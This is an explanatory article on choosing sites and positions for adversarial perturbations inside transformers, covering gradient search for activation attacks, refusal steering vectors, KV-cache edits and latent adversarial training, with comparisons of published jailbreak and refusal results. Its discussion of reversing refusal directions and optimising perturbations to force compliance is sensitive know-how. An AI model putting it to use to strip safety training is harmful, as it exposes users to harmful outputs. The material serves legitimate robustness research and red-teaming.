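# Choosing where to inject adversarial perturbations inside a transformer

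## What is an adversarial perturbation inside a transformer?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the data in a neural network, which a tester or an attacker chooses to make the network give a bad output. With an image classifier, they usually change the image itself. Text is harder to perturb this way because it is made of discrete pieces, so a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. But anyone who has a language model's weights can run the model on an ordinary prompt, pause the computation partway, add a vector to the numbers computed so far, and let the run continue. Most current language models are transformers, which have several places where this vector can be added.

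### One token through one block

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. From then on every position in the text has a running vector of fixed width, the residual stream, and each of the model's blocks (or layers) adds to it twice. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two additions at position i as

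x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

where xᵢ is the residual stream as it enters the block and xᵢ′ is the residual stream as it leaves. The formulas omit normalisation, a rescaling that most models apply to a copy of the vector before each of the two sub-layers.

In the question "How do I boil an egg?", the block normalises a copy of the vector for the token "egg", and three learned matrices turn that copy into a query, a key and a value. The query determines which tokens "egg" draws on, the key determines how much weight later tokens give to "egg", and the value is what they receive from it. An attention head computes the weights by taking the dot product of the query with each available key, dividing by the square root of the key's width, and exponentiating (Zhu and Zhu, 2026, *One Token Can Be Enough*). The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

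A transformer block runs many attention heads in parallel. It joins their outputs and multiplies them by a matrix called the output projection (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026, *MetaSteer*). The product is the attention output, which the block adds to the residual stream. Perturbing the heads' outputs before the projection is therefore different from perturbing the attention output, even if both are called "attention".

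A second normalised copy of the residual stream then goes through the MLP, a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The result, called the MLP output, is also added to the stream. Attention is therefore the only step that moves information between positions. After the last block, a final matrix and a softmax turn the residual stream at a position into probabilities for the next token.

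### From the prompt to the answer

Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a change at "boil" can affect the later word "egg", but not the other way around.

A transformer generates text in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel, producing the first token of the answer and a store of keys and values called the KV cache (*PrefillShare*, 2026). During decoding, it produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, reusing the keys and values of earlier tokens because they don't change. The cache holds a key and a value for every past position at every layer, each a linear projection of the hidden state there (*InfoFlow KV*, 2026). Each decoding step adds one entry per layer. According to the survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), the cache holds S + T positions after a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T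 tokens.

After prefill, the model no longer uses the prompt's residual vectors. The prompt influences the rest of the answer only through the cache and the answer tokens already chosen. Editing the finished cache cannot change the first answer token, because prefill has already produced it.

Software also wraps the user's text in a chat template before a chat model receives it. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reproduces the Llama-3 template, which adds a marker that ends the user's turn and a short header containing the word "assistant" after the user's message. Arditi and colleagues call everything in the template after the user's text the post-instruction tokens. These tokens are the same for every request, but their internal vectors depend on the whole request through attention. The last of them is the final prompt position, so "perturbing the final token" nearly always means perturbing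 part of the template rather than a word the user wrote. The final token can also differ in reasoning models. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) adds a marker that opens the model's reasoning, plus a line break, after the usual template. Two papers that report results for the final position may therefore have changed different tokens.

### The perturbation and its budget

Let h be the vector at the chosen site and position. A perturbation replaces it with

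h + δ, where ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote Euclidean length, and ε is the budget, which limits the length of δ. Without that limit we would learn little, because a long enough δ outweighs h and can make any model fail.

Papers apply the budget in different ways. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) fixes the length of δ and searches only over its direction. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) sets an upper bound on the length, separately at each layer it perturbs. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) also clips the perturbed values to the range of unperturbed values in the same batch, to lower the risk of landing in an irrelevant region.

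Perturbing many positions introduces another ambiguity. Chen and colleagues add the same vector at every token. One could instead add a different vector at each position, which for a 50-token prompt means 50 times as many free parameters. If ε then limits each position separately, the combined change can be √50 (about 7) times as long as a change at a single position with the same ε.

### How projected gradient descent finds δ

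The standard search method is projected gradient descent, which Casper and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues. The search changes only δ and keeps the model's weights fixed. It starts with δ at zero or at a small random vector. At each of a set number of steps, it runs the model with h + δ in place of h, and a loss function measures how far the output is from what the attacker wants. Backpropagation then gives the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry of δ. The search moves δ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If δ is now longer than ε, the search projects it back to length ε by shrinking it without changing its direction. With ε = 1, the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

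Gradient-based search for δ works because internal values are continuous. Casper and colleagues note that tokenisation is not differentiable, so an attacker who can only alter text has no gradient to follow directly and must search among discrete tokens. Gradient-based search may not find the best δ within the budget, so a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one.

*Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2025) adds δ to a cached key and describes a similar search, but its printed algorithm caps the gradient at each step and never shortens δ itself. After K steps of size η, δ can be as long as Kηε, so the paper's ε is not a budget in the sense above.

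### What the attacker aims for

An untargeted attack maximises the model's loss on the correct answer y, so any wrong output counts as a success, even nonsense. Casper and colleagues train against attacks of this kind. A targeted attack instead minimises the model's loss on a chosen output ỹ.

In safety work the right output is often a refusal, and refusal training fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues pair each request with one harmless and one harmful completion. A "toward" term in the loss raises the probability of the harmless completion, and an "away" term lowers the probability of the harmful one. Their targeted adversary minimises the same loss with the two labels swapped, so it pushes the model towards compliance and away from refusal.

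Chen and colleagues object that fixed targets yield much the same kind of compliance each time, whereas real jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) vary a good deal. Their adversary searches for several early-layer vectors that each cause a large shift at a deeper layer, rather than for vectors that produce a specified output. Each vector's shift must have a consistent direction across harmful prompts, and that direction must differ from one vector to the next.

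Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge finds that the model did what it was trained to refuse. The rate's accuracy depends on the judge's. Arditi and colleagues count refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and add a classifier for harmful content because phrase-matching cannot tell a harmful answer from an incoherent one. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automatic grader built on GPT-4o and estimated, after checking by hand, that in some cases most of its "successes" may have been false positives. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that even the ranking of models depends on how success is measured.

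The test set-up can matter just as much. When Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2 7B so that it could no longer write one refusal-related direction into its residual stream, the attack success rate was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. So success rates for different sites are comparable only if they were measured with the same judge, prompts and template.

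### Optimised perturbations and steering vectors

Much of the published evidence on sites and positions comes from steering vectors, which are not optimised against a loss. The common method, difference in means, involves running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averaging each set's internal vectors at one layer and position, and subtracting one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Adding the result at one layer, across all positions, makes chat models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. A site that works well for inducing refusal need not be the best site for an attack. An attacker can use the same method by reversing the vector's sign, and Chen and colleagues describe a family of training methods that do roughly this.

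A steering vector is one of many possible perturbations with the same norm. For any given loss, the best perturbation of that norm, applied at the same site and positions, would do at least as well as the steering vector. Weak steering at a site therefore does not show that the site is safe from attack.

Perturbations also differ in how many prompts they must work on. A per-prompt perturbation comes from a new search for each prompt, and with enough freedom it may succeed simply by forcing the model to output a particular string of words. A universal perturbation is a single δ that must work across many prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) use only universal attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, because they want to credit success to something the model can already do rather than to forced output. Steering vectors are universal by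 construction because they come from averages. Comparing steering with per-prompt attacks therefore changes both how the perturbation is found and how many prompts it must work on.

### Testing models and training them

Researchers perturb internals for two purposes. The first is to test models whose weights are public or might leak. An attacker who has the weights can do everything described above, so tests that only vary the prompt miss part of the threat. Che and colleagues argue that perturbing internals is useful for testing closed models too. Nobody can try every prompt, so the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that exists. Perturbing internals puts the model under more stress than prompts would, just as engineers in other fields test structures under loads heavier than they expect in use. Among 65 models made from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by trying to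 remove hazardous biology knowledge, the success of internal perturbations correlated with that of text attacks. Among nine models trained for refusal, they found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation, which they attributed to the small sample.

The other purpose is latent adversarial training, which nests the search for δ inside ordinary training:

min over θ of the sum over examples of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the loss on y, given h + δ ].

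Here θ stands for the model's weights. The inner step finds a harmful δ for the current weights, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. In practice, the attackers that developers worry about usually can't access the model's internals. Casper and colleagues want models that withstand jailbreaks, hidden triggers and other failures that no one foresaw, and they state that resistance to internal perturbations is not their goal.

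### The grid of choices

Whoever injects a perturbation has to choose a site and a set of positions. Four sites and three position sets give twelve combinations.

| Site | All positions | Prompt only | Final prompt position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Running vector at every token, answer included | Running vector at each prompt token | Running vector at the last template token |
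| Attention output | Attention's addition at every token | Attention's addition at each prompt token | Attention's addition at the last template token |
| MLP output | MLP's addition at every token | MLP's addition at each prompt token | MLP's addition at the last template token |
| KV cache | Keys or values of every token, including new entries during the answer | Stored keys or values of the prompt | Stored key or value of the last template token |

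According to Jafari and colleagues, interventions during a run most often target the residual stream, but they can also target MLP components or attention heads. In the residual stream, Chen and colleagues intervene at all positions, while Sheshadri and colleagues intervene only on the prompt because their attacker and model optimise for different completions and share only the prompt. Zhu and Zhu study steering that starts at the final prompt position and stops soon after, sometimes after that single token. Each of these options also requires choosing a layer.

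One way to judge a cell is by strength, or how much a perturbation changes the output for a given budget. We can measure this by the attack success rate at a fixed ε, or by the smallest ε that reaches a fixed success rate. Either way, the typical size of the vectors at each site matters, because an ε of 1 is a small change to a vector of length 100 but a large one to a vector of length 2. Casper and colleagues had a related concern, that individual neurons have different ranges, so they tried a normalised measure of distance. It made no clear difference to their results, but they were not comparing the four sites with each other.

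The second criterion is transfer, meaning whether a δ found on some prompts also works on other prompts, at other positions or in other models. Transfer to other models is the hardest to arrange because δ has as many entries as the vector it modifies, so it must be converted to a new size before it can be added to a model of a different width.

Perturbations also differ in how closely they resemble the effects of real input. An internal state is reachable if some text would produce it. Casper and colleagues note that not all internal states are reachable, because a layer's outputs do not generally fill the space available to them. Hardly any perturbed state can be reachable in this strict sense, since there are finitely many prompts of a given length and a continuum of possible δ. It is more useful to ask whether h + δ lies close to states that text does produce, or has similar effects later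 in the model.

How much it matters whether a prompt could produce the same internal state as a perturbation depends on the purpose. Someone attacking an open-weight model can change its activations directly, so a perturbation that no prompt could imitate is still a real threat. The answer is less clear for latent adversarial training. Casper and colleagues see an advantage in perturbations that aren't limited to what prompts can produce, since they let training cover failures for which nobody has found a prompt. But a developer could also waste training effort, and perhaps make the model less useful, by training against states that no user can bring about.

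## How does a change at each site reach the output?

Adding a vector to the attention output has exactly the same effect as adding it to the residual stream just after attention, and the same is true of the MLP output and the stream just after the MLP. Three of the four rows in the grid therefore describe the same kind of change at different points along the residual stream. If an experiment finds a difference between those rows, the cause must be the point in the block, the vector or its size. The KV cache is different because some changes to it have no counterpart in the residual stream, and vice versa.

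### Two exact identities

Write a for the attention output and m for the MLP output. The block's two additions to the residual stream x are then

x̃ = x + a and x′ = x̃ + m.

Adding δ to the attention output gives

x + (a + δ) = (x + a) + δ = x̃ + δ,

which is the result of adding δ to the residual stream between attention and the MLP. Adding δ to the MLP output gives x̃ + (m + δ) = x′ + δ, which is the result of adding δ to the residual stream as it enters the next block.

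These identities hold for any δ, so they cover both steering vectors and optimised perturbations. The length of δ is also the same at both sites, so a budget of ε at the attention output is equivalent to a budget of ε just after it. Two gradient searches, one at each site, would compute the same gradients and take the same steps if they began at the same starting point, so any difference between their success rates would come from rounding error or a bug.

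In a model with 32 blocks, δ can be added to the residual stream at 65 distinct points, one before the first block and one after each of the 64 sub-layers. "The residual stream at layer 12" can mean the stream entering the block, leaving it or halfway through, and adding δ at each of these points gives a different perturbation. If δ is added before attention, it changes the attention sub-layer's output and can affect later tokens in the same block, but if it is added after attention, it cannot affect later tokens until the next block.

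| δ goes into | Same as adding δ to | First sub-layer to read it | First block in which later tokens read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering block 10 | MLP output of block 9 | Attention in block 10 | Block 10 |
| Attention output of block 10 | Residual stream between attention and MLP in block 10 | MLP in block 10 | Block 11 |
| MLP output of block 10 | Residual stream entering block 11 | Attention in block 11 | Block 11 |
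| Cached key or value in block 10 | No single residual change | Attention in block 10, at later tokens | Block 10 |

In the last block, no attention step follows either sub-layer's output, so adding δ to one of those outputs affects only the prediction at the same position. At an ordinary prompt token, the model doesn't use that prediction, so δ has no effect. Where the model does use the prediction, a δ added to the last MLP output passes only through a final normalisation and the matrix that produces token probabilities, making some tokens more likely and others less likely.

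In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one vector at a time, each at a different layer, to raise accuracy on maths problems. These vectors are optimised universal perturbations, though with a harmless aim. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to open its answer with "To". Appending "To" to the prompt produced about 75% of that vector's accuracy gain.

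### Where the identities fail

The identities assume the block adds each sub-layer's output to the stream unchanged. Some models, including recent Gemma models, normalise that output first, so x̃ = x + Norm(a). The usual method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight.

Adding δ before this step gives Norm(a + δ). If δ equals a, the sum is 2a, which the normalisation scales back down, so the perturbation has no effect. If δ is very long, the result takes on δ's direction but not its length. An attack at this point can therefore level off as ε grows even if the model isn't resistant to it. Adding δ after the normalisation instead puts it into the residual stream unchanged. Researchers can't simply remove the normalisation to get a cleaner experiment. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that doing so in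 Gemma models makes the residual stream collapse.

The other exception is a change made before the output projection. If z is the joined output of the heads and W_O is the projection matrix, then a = zW_O, and adding δ to z changes the attention output by δW_O. This vector generally has a different direction and length from δ, so an ε before the projection isn't comparable with an ε after it. Perturbing one head is also more restrictive than perturbing all of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output has 4,096 entries, but each head contributes only 128 numbers to z, so changing one head can move the output in at most 128 independent directions. The same reasoning applies to changes inside the MLP, before its last matrix.

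### What later layers do with δ

Every block adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so δ stays in the sum to the end. The change in the final residual vector at the perturbed position is δ plus the changes it causes in the outputs of later sub-layers. A δ added late affects the final vector mostly through δ itself, while one added early has many later layers whose outputs it can change.

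Sinii and colleagues' vectors show this difference, since they worked by different means even though all were trained for the same goal. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the team measured the average shift each vector caused at the end of the network. Shifts from vectors at different layers before the last were similar to one another, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The last-layer vector's shift had a similarity of only about 0.21 with the others.

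With RMSNorm, the normalised copy that each later sub-layer reads is

γ ⊙ (x + δ) / RMS(x + δ),

where γ holds the learned weights and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The original content x and the perturbation δ share a denominator, so a longer δ leaves less room for x. When δ is much longer than x, the sub-layer sees little else.

Normalisation can also weaken a perturbation. Sinii and colleagues' vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average accuracy of about 21%, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. They traced the loss to the normalisation at the input to layer 25, since a vector trained just after that step recovered most of the lost accuracy.

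Much steering work adds the same vector at every position. In the next attention sub-layer, this shifts every value in the same way, and because attention weights sum to 1, the shift reaches every head's output whatever the weights are. The keys also shift together, but this adds the same constant to all of a query's scores, which doesn't change the weights the softmax produces. The cancellation isn't exact, because normalisation scales each position differently and most models rotate keys according to position. Changes to the queries can also alter the weights. Even so, most of the effect probably passes through the values.

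Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that refusal steering depended much less on changes in attention weights than on changes in the value vectors or the vector's direct effect on the MLPs. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, adding difference-in-means refusal vectors at every position, with one sign to induce refusal and the other to bypass it. At each step of the answer, they ran the model without the vector and recorded its attention weights, then ran it with the vector while holding those weights fixed. This reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average. Holding the value vectors at their unsteered level reduced it by 64%, and removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs reduced it by 45%. These reductions need not sum to 100% because a change in one component can affect the others.

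Keys may matter more when the perturbation differs between tokens. A δ at a single token changes only that token's key, so there is no common shift for the softmax to cancel. An optimiser that can choose a different vector at each position can also exploit the keys.

Moving a fixed vector from one point to another can also make the new point look weaker than it is. Sinii and colleagues took the vector they had trained for the stream entering the last block and inserted it after attention instead, which by the first identity means adding it to the attention output. The moved vector kept over half its benefit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 70% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A new vector trained at the later point matched the original in both models.

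### Keys reweight, values rewrite

In symbols, an attention head's output for a later token with query q is

o = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) and sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√dₖ,

where kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, sⱼ is the token's score, wⱼ is its attention weight, and dₖ is the width of a key.

Changing the keys changes the scores and so the weights. The new weights are still positive and sum to 1, so the output is still a weighted average of the same values. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the values. For two values it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. With the values fixed, no change to the keys, however large, can move the head's output outside this set.

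A change to one key is even more limited. Adding Δk to the key of token j multiplies that token's weight, relative to every other token's, by exp(q·Δk/√dₖ). The other tokens' weights stay in the same proportions to one another, so the output can only move along the line between vⱼ and the weighted average of the other values.

Adding Δv to the value of token j shifts the head's output by wⱼΔv, where wⱼ is the attention weight on token j. This shift can point in any direction the head can represent, and it can move the output outside the convex hull of the original values. The drawback is that a small wⱼ shrinks the shift. If a later token gives token j only 1% of its attention, only 1% of the change reaches the output at that later token.

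If two cached tokens have equal scores and scalar values of 0 and 1, their weights are ½ and ½, so the output is 0.5. Raising the second token's score by ln 3 makes its weight three times the first one's, so the weights become ¼ and ¾ and the output becomes 0.75. Raising the second token's value by 0.5 instead gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 1.5, which is also 0.75.

The two edits produce the same output here, but only the value edit can push it outside the range from 0 to 1. Raising the score further brings the output closer to 1 but never past it, whereas raising the value by 2 instead of 0.5 gives an output of 1.5.

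Key and value edits also affect other later tokens differently. Suppose another token starts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on values of 0 and 1, so its output is 0.1. Raising the second score by ln 3 increases its output to 0.25, while raising the second value by 0.5 increases it only to 0.15. In a real model, the change in score from a key edit depends on each token's query, so the same Δk can increase one token's attention to the edited position and reduce another's.

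How large a key edit must be also depends on the query. The shortest Δk that raises a score by ln 3 is in the direction of q and has length ln 3 × √dₖ/‖q‖, which is about 1.2 for keys of width 128 and a query of length 10.

The hull argument covers one head in one layer, with the query and values held fixed. In a whole model, the reweighted output enters the reading token's residual stream and changes that token's queries, keys and values in later blocks. Editing only the keys can therefore still move later layers far from their usual states.

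### Cache edits and residual changes

A change to the residual stream at a token affects both its key and its value. Zhu and Zhu point out that a δ can change the key without changing the value if it lies in a direction that the value matrix maps to zero. (This ignores normalisation, which rescales the whole vector.) Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has many such directions, because its value matrix maps 4,096 dimensions to 1,024. But a δ chosen to suit one layer stays in the stream and also changes the token's keys and values in all later layers.

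A cache edit has no such side effects on the edited token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edit the cache once, after prefill, at one token position. In each layer l they replace the key Kₗ and the value Vₗ with

Kₗ + cᵏSₗᵏ and Vₗ + cᵛSₗᵛ,

where the S terms are steering vectors for that layer and the two constants set their strength. The model doesn't process stored entries any further, so an edit in layer 5 leaves the same token's entries in layer 6 as they were. One could change a key in layer 10 and a value in layer 20 and nothing else. A single residual change can't do this.

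A cache edit can also make keys and values longer than any residual change could. Keys and values are computed from a normalised copy of the residual stream, so their length stays bounded however large δ is. A cache edit comes after that normalisation, so only the budget limits its length.

Belitsky and colleagues argue that cache edits avoid the compounding that makes ordinary steering unstable, which is true of the stored entries but less clearly true of the later tokens that read them. A later token reads an edited entry in layer 1, carries the result into layer 2, and reads another edited entry there, so the effects of 32 separate edits can still build up in its residual stream.

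A change to the residual stream during prefill can affect the keys and values of later prompt tokens, but an edit to a finished cache can't. Suppose the prompt is "How do I boil an egg?" and someone perturbs the residual stream at "boil" during prefill. The later word "egg" attends to the altered keys and values of "boil", so its own keys and values change too, and the first token of the answer may also change. If they edit only the stored entries for "boil" after prefill, the keys and values of "egg" stay the same because they were computed from the original entries.

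Much of this difference comes from timing. A token before the final prompt position affects later text only through its keys and values. Editing those entries during prefill, in every layer and before any later token attends to them, could therefore reproduce the effect of any residual change at that token. After prefill, copying in the entire cache from a separate run of the perturbed model could reproduce everything except the first answer token. Belitsky and colleagues avoid this exception by appending a neutral token, such as a line break, to the prompt. The edited token is then no longer the last one, so the model uses its altered entries before producing any of the answer.

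### How many numbers can each site change?

Llama-3.1-8B has a residual stream of width 4,096, so a perturbation at one point in the stream and one token can change 4,096 numbers. The model's 32 query heads share eight sets of keys and values, and each key and value has width 128. One token's cache in one layer therefore holds 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers for keys and as many for values, or 2,048 in total. Across all 32 layers, the token's cache holds 65,536 numbers.

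These counts are another reason why one residual change can't imitate every cache edit. A residual change has 4,096 numbers with which to set the cache's 65,536, so it can't produce the vast majority of possible edits. Within a single layer, however, the residual stream has twice as many free numbers as the cache.

Much of the cache's apparent advantage comes from comparing all its layers with a single point in the residual stream. Perturbing the residual stream at the entrance to all 32 blocks gives 131,072 free numbers per token, twice as many as in the cache. Comparisons should therefore use the same number of layers at both sites, or they will partly measure the effect of perturbing more layers.

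Perturbing more numbers helps an optimiser only if some of the added numbers influence the loss. A perturbation of small size ε can change the loss by at most about ε‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed numbers. Adding numbers that hardly affect the output barely increases ‖g‖. The number of entries matters even less for a steering vector, because no optimiser searches over them.

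### What counts as the same size?

Suppose the residual vector at some position has length 20 and the attention output there has length 2. A δ of length 1 is 5% of the residual vector's length but 50% of the attention output's. Absolute matching uses the same ε at both sites, while relative matching sets ε to the same fraction of each site's typical length. A 10% relative budget therefore allows a δ of length 2 in the residual stream and 0.2 at the attention output.

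The two rules can rank sites differently. Suppose a perturbation can change the loss by 1 per unit of length in the residual stream entering the block, and by 1.5 per unit at the attention output. With ε = 1 at both sites, the perturbation at the attention output can change the loss more, by 1.5 compared with 1. With 10% at each site, the perturbation in the residual stream can change it more, by 2 compared with 0.3.

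Relative matching can even make two equivalent sites look different. By the first identity, adding δ to the attention output has the same effect as adding it to the stream just after attention. But a 10% budget measured against the stream allows a δ ten times as long as one measured against the attention output, so the residual stream would look much more vulnerable only because its δ is allowed to be larger.

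The effect of a perturbation δ on later layers is best judged by its length relative to the residual stream it joins. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the same update barely affects a long residual vector but can substantially rotate a short one. A δ of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 20 turns it by about 3 degrees, and the same δ turns a vector of length 2 by about 27 degrees. Even if the attention output is short, adding δ there produces only the smaller rotation, because that output is added to the long stream before the MLP reads the sum. The length of the site's own vector is a better reference for measuring how far δ takes that site's values from their normal range.

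The gap between the length of the residual stream and the lengths of the sub-layer outputs also changes with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured these lengths in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The residual stream grew quickly from layer to layer, while the sub-layer outputs grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the outputs dropped sharply around the middle of the network, most of all in attention, then rose again in the last few layers. With a fixed ε, a δ in the stream is therefore a smaller share of it in deeper layers. With a fixed percentage, the residual budget exceeds the attention-output budget by a wider margin in the later layers.

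A single very long vector can inflate the average length used to set a perturbation budget. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the norm at the first position, which holds an automatic start-of-text marker, peaks at 310 times the reference level in layer 2. Suppose one token's vector in a 50-token prompt has length 310 and the others have length 1. The average is about 7.2, so a budget of 10% of the average would allow a δ of length 0.72, or 72% of the length of an ordinary token's vector. Using the median or leaving out the first position avoids this problem.

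Changes to cached keys and values need separate measures of size because changes of equal length affect the output differently. A change to a key affects the output through the query and the softmax, while a change to a value is added to the output in proportion to the attention weight. With a single ε over both, the split of the budget depends on the optimiser, and the result is weak evidence about either one alone. Belitsky and colleagues set the two strengths separately.

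Published comparisons use both matching rules. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) used steering vectors to push models towards refusal, a defensive test. With the same absolute push on Mistral-7B, there was no clear difference between the attention output and the residual stream. With the same relative push on RWKV-6, a recurrent model without attention, steering the sub-layer output had an effect but steering the residual stream did not. Because the architectures also differ, the contrast can't be attributed to the matching rule alone.

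## Does it matter whether the residual stream, attention output or MLP output is perturbed?

Studies that find one of these three sites more effective than another usually vary something else too, such as the vector, its length or the layer. Nearly all of these studies use steering vectors, so they are only indirect evidence of what an attacker could achieve by optimising a perturbation at each site.

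### Where a vector comes from and where it goes

Anyone who uses a steering vector must choose where to record the activations whose averages give the vector and where to add the vector when the model runs. Most studies use the same site for both. If steering then works better at the attention output than in the residual stream, we can't tell which choice made the difference.

Bosco and Srinivasan used a control to separate the choices. They pushed models towards refusal, so a lower attack success rate means a stronger push. The harmful prompts used prefix injection, a jailbreak that gets the model to open its reply with agreement. When a classifier flagged a prompt, they added difference-in-means refusal vectors throughout the answer, in every second block from 10 to 24. On Mistral-7B, each vector had length 2, which is about 9% of the residual stream's typical length in those blocks (22.0)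 but 2.5 times the attention output's (0.79).

They ran the same control on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has a recurrent "mixer" in each block in place of both attention and the MLP. Each condition had 100 prompts, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Vector measured at | Vector added to | Attack success, Mistral-7B | Attack success, Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention or mixer output | Attention or mixer output | 15.0% (9.3 to 23.3) | 6.0% |
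| Attention or mixer output | Residual stream | 23.0% (15.8 to 32.2) | 6.0% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 48.0% | 100.0% |

In a separate test of different perturbation strengths, prefix injection succeeded on 97% of prompts when Mistral-7B was unperturbed. Moving the same vector from the attention output to the residual stream reduced the effect by 8 percentage points. Replacing it with a vector measured in the residual stream reduced the effect by another 25 points.

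Overlapping intervals don't prove that two effects are equal. If we treat the conditions as independent samples, the 8-point gap has a 95% interval from about −3 to +19 points, so the attention output could still have a sizeable advantage. Bosco and Srinivasan also report that the two sites can differ on Mistral-7B at other strengths, with either one ahead. The 25-point gap is better supported, with an interval from about 12 to 38 points.

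A high success rate doesn't always mean that the model complied. On Falcon-Mamba, the vector measured in the residual stream mostly produced repetitive text, which the judge counted as a successful attack. Some of Mistral-7B's 48.0% success rate may also come from repetitive text. The test also covers only the first 64 tokens of each answer. When the limit was raised to 256 tokens, Falcon-Mamba's steered success rate rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but only about a tenth of the answers were coherent.

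The identities from the previous section explain why the two sites gave such similar results. A Falcon-Mamba block adds only the mixer output to its residual stream, so adding δ to that output is the same as adding it to the stream leaving the block. The two conditions had to agree, so the matching 6.0% is mainly a check on the code. In Mistral-7B, δ enters before the block's MLP when added to the attention output, and after it when added to the residual stream. The only direct difference is therefore whether the MLP in each of the eight steered blocks receives the δ added in that block. We expect this to have a modest effect, though its direction isn't obvious in advance.

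The control lacks a fourth condition, in which the vector measured in the residual stream is injected into the attention output. If the explanation above is right, that condition should also give a success rate near 48%.

### Why the measuring site matters

The residual stream holds the sum of everything earlier layers have written, so its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts can differ in many ways that have little to do with refusal. A difference-in-means vector includes all of these differences.

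Bosco and Srinivasan measured one such overlap, using jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. They computed the direction in which this persona wrapper shifts the activations of a harmful prompt. For a strong persona jailbreak on Mistral-7B, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the refusal direction in the residual stream, but −0.02 at the attention output. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 0.55 and 0.17. Pushing the residual stream towards refusal therefore also pushes it partly towards the persona.

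The team then added the refusal vector and removed the persona direction at the same time. In Mistral-7B, this cut attack success from 97.0% to 5.0% at the attention output but left it at 100.0% in the residual stream. The team attributes the failure to the overlap between the two directions, because removing the persona direction also removes part of the refusal vector. But at a cosine of 0.76, the removal shortens the refusal vector by only about a third, so the overlap may not be the whole explanation. The test also changed the extraction and injection sites together, so it can't replace the control.

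Another of their experiments always applied the push in the residual stream and varied only where the vector was measured. It scaled the push to the length of each token's residual vector, so its results aren't directly comparable with the table above. On Mistral-7B, with a push 20% as long as the residual vector, the vector measured in the residual stream left only 2.5% of the outputs coherent. The vector measured at the attention output left all of them coherent and lowered attack success from 100% to 60%.

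Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result for small pushes. At 5% of the residual length, the vector measured in the residual stream lowered attack success from 27.5% to 7.5%, while the vector measured at the attention output lowered it to 20.0%. All outputs were coherent with either vector. The difference could be noise, since it amounts to 3 successes versus 8 with 40 prompts per condition. The residual vector also had a narrow working range. At 10%, its measured success rate jumped to 100% and over a quarter of the outputs broke down. Measuring at the attention output may be a safer default, but it doesn't give the better vector at every strength.

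### Attention output against MLP output

Bosco and Srinivasan also compared the attention output with the MLP output, again by pushing towards refusal. They tried several strengths, each a multiple of the typical length at the site, and reported the most effective one that kept at least 90% of the outputs coherent. The fifth column below gives these strengths as absolute lengths.

| Model | Site | Typical length | Strength, relative to that length | Absolute length of push | Attack success |
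|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Attention output | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 | 100.0% → 85.0% |
| Mistral-7B | MLP output | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 100.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 27.5% → 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MLP output | 1.69 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 27.5% → 2.5% |

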